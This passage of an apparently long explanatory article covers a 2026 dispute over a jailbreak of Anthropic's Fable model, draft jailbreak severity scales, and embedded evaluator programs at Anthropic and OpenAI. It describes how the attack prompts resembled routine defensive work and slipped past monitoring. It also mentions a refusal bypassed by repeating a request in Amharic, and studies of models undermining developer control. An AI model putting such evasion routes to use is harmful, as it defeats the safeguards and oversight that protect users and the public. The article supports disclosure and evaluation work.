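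Anthropic argued that the flaw gave attackers almost nothing new. Less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that no leading provider could meet. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

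Most outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the research. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work that security teams need. But the public could not read Amazon's report, and she had seen it because Anthropic asked her to review it, Fortune (2026) reported.

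In an open letter, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly and scientifically. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they argued other models had equivalent abilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they also considered Fable's safeguards unusually oversensitive. The signatories knew the subject well, though many probably wanted to use the model themselves. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

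The comparison with other models is the best public evidence, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. It supports Anthropic's claim that this report did not justify a shutdown. The government published no evidence to the contrary. The National Security Agency may have confirmed that the technique worked, but that would not show whether the technique gave attackers anything they didn't already have. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a technique used to expose simple flaws would later expose serious ones.

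None of these accounts credits Anthropic's monitoring with finding the technique. Anthropic had described its monitoring as a way to detect successful attacks quickly, but according to Herrera and Nolan, it learned of this one from Amazon. The prompts resembled routine defensive work, so a monitor might not have flagged them. Outside testers can therefore expose a weakness that monitoring would miss.

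On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

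During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no common way to judge how serious the flaw was. Anthropic has since worked on its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak's level on the scale depends on its total score across four questions.

| Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain over existing tools? | Answers that greatly speed up even an expert's work |
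| On how many tasks does the jailbreak work? | One technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Little skill at prompting and few retries |
| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | A technique that is already public or easy to discover |

Unreliable answers lower the first score because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the useful ones. Anthropic can raise the final level if a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws, or has revealed something alarming, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

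By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably have received a 0, because other available models could do the same work. The government could have disputed this, and the draft does not name anyone to settle the dispute. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to run the comparison.

CNAS instead proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. It would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. That would address the main weakness of Anthropic's draft, that a company has an interest in giving its own product's flaws low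 scores. But CNAS would also have the agencies authorize public disclosure, so a researcher might need the government's permission to publish.

### What testers can learn about reporting a flaw

An outside tester who reports a jailbreak should first try the same requests on other models, within those models' rules, and include the results. In the Fable dispute, this comparison mattered more than whether the jailbreak worked. The report should also state how many attempts failed and what the tester could not get the model to do. Without those details, an official may mistake a narrow flaw for a general one, or a provider may dismiss a serious flaw as isolated.

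The tester should also decide in advance whom to tell and when. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but the government acted within about a day of Jassy's call, before Anthropic had deployed a fix. Unless people are in immediate danger, a tester should normally give the provider a fixed time to respond before telling the government. Amazon's researchers may not have had that choice, because Jassy, their chief executive, raised the matter himself. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

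The episode may discourage some testers from reporting. A student might hesitate to send in a jailbreak if she thought hundreds of millions of people could lose a service because of it. In practice, a student is unlikely to reach the Treasury secretary, so her problem is getting anyone to act. Anthropic has made reporting somewhat easier by opening a channel for suspected Fable jailbreaks and promising to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

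Providers may also become more suspicious of outside testers. Some companies that find flaws in a model compete with its developer, and an exaggerated report could take a rival's product off the market. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt a rival, and as a major investor in Anthropic it stood to lose money from the shutdown. But a government that acts on such reports should reproduce the result and compare it with results from other models before ordering a withdrawal.

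### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that outsiders should examine the safety evidence and publish their conclusions, because it could not publish all of that evidence itself without helping attackers or competitors. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

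Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions.

A developer with the right to redact a report can still remove a great deal from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and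 whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

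Apollo plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

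Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. One said the parties had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. The companies feared trade secrets would reach competitors, which is a reasonable concern when one organization works for both companies. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an organization that wants to be invited back has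 a reason to avoid disputes with them.

### Why unannounced tests are still needed

Embedded evaluators can examine things that no outsider can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to an alarm. The student would not learn any of this by sending prompts.

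But neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators will measure how often bans stop someone who is developing a jailbreak on an ordinary account, which unannounced evaluators can test. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. METR plans to assess monitoring in those settings, but apparently only monitoring for misbehavior by the models, not by customers. The new arrangements therefore add to unannounced testing but cannot replace it.

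Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. For the pair of tests, evaluators would need access to the rules that apply to individual accounts. They could then check whether the provider had given registered testers a stricter filter, which would be faster and more conclusive than comparing hundreds of answers from outside. They could also hold the list of testers who use ordinary accounts and confirm that the employees reviewing flags had not seen it.

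They should not play the attackers themselves, because people who know the thresholds can avoid bans that would catch a real criminal. Six people in an office also cannot think of everything a service's users will try. The translator found her flaw because she spoke Amharic and happened to use it to repeat a request the model had refused in English.
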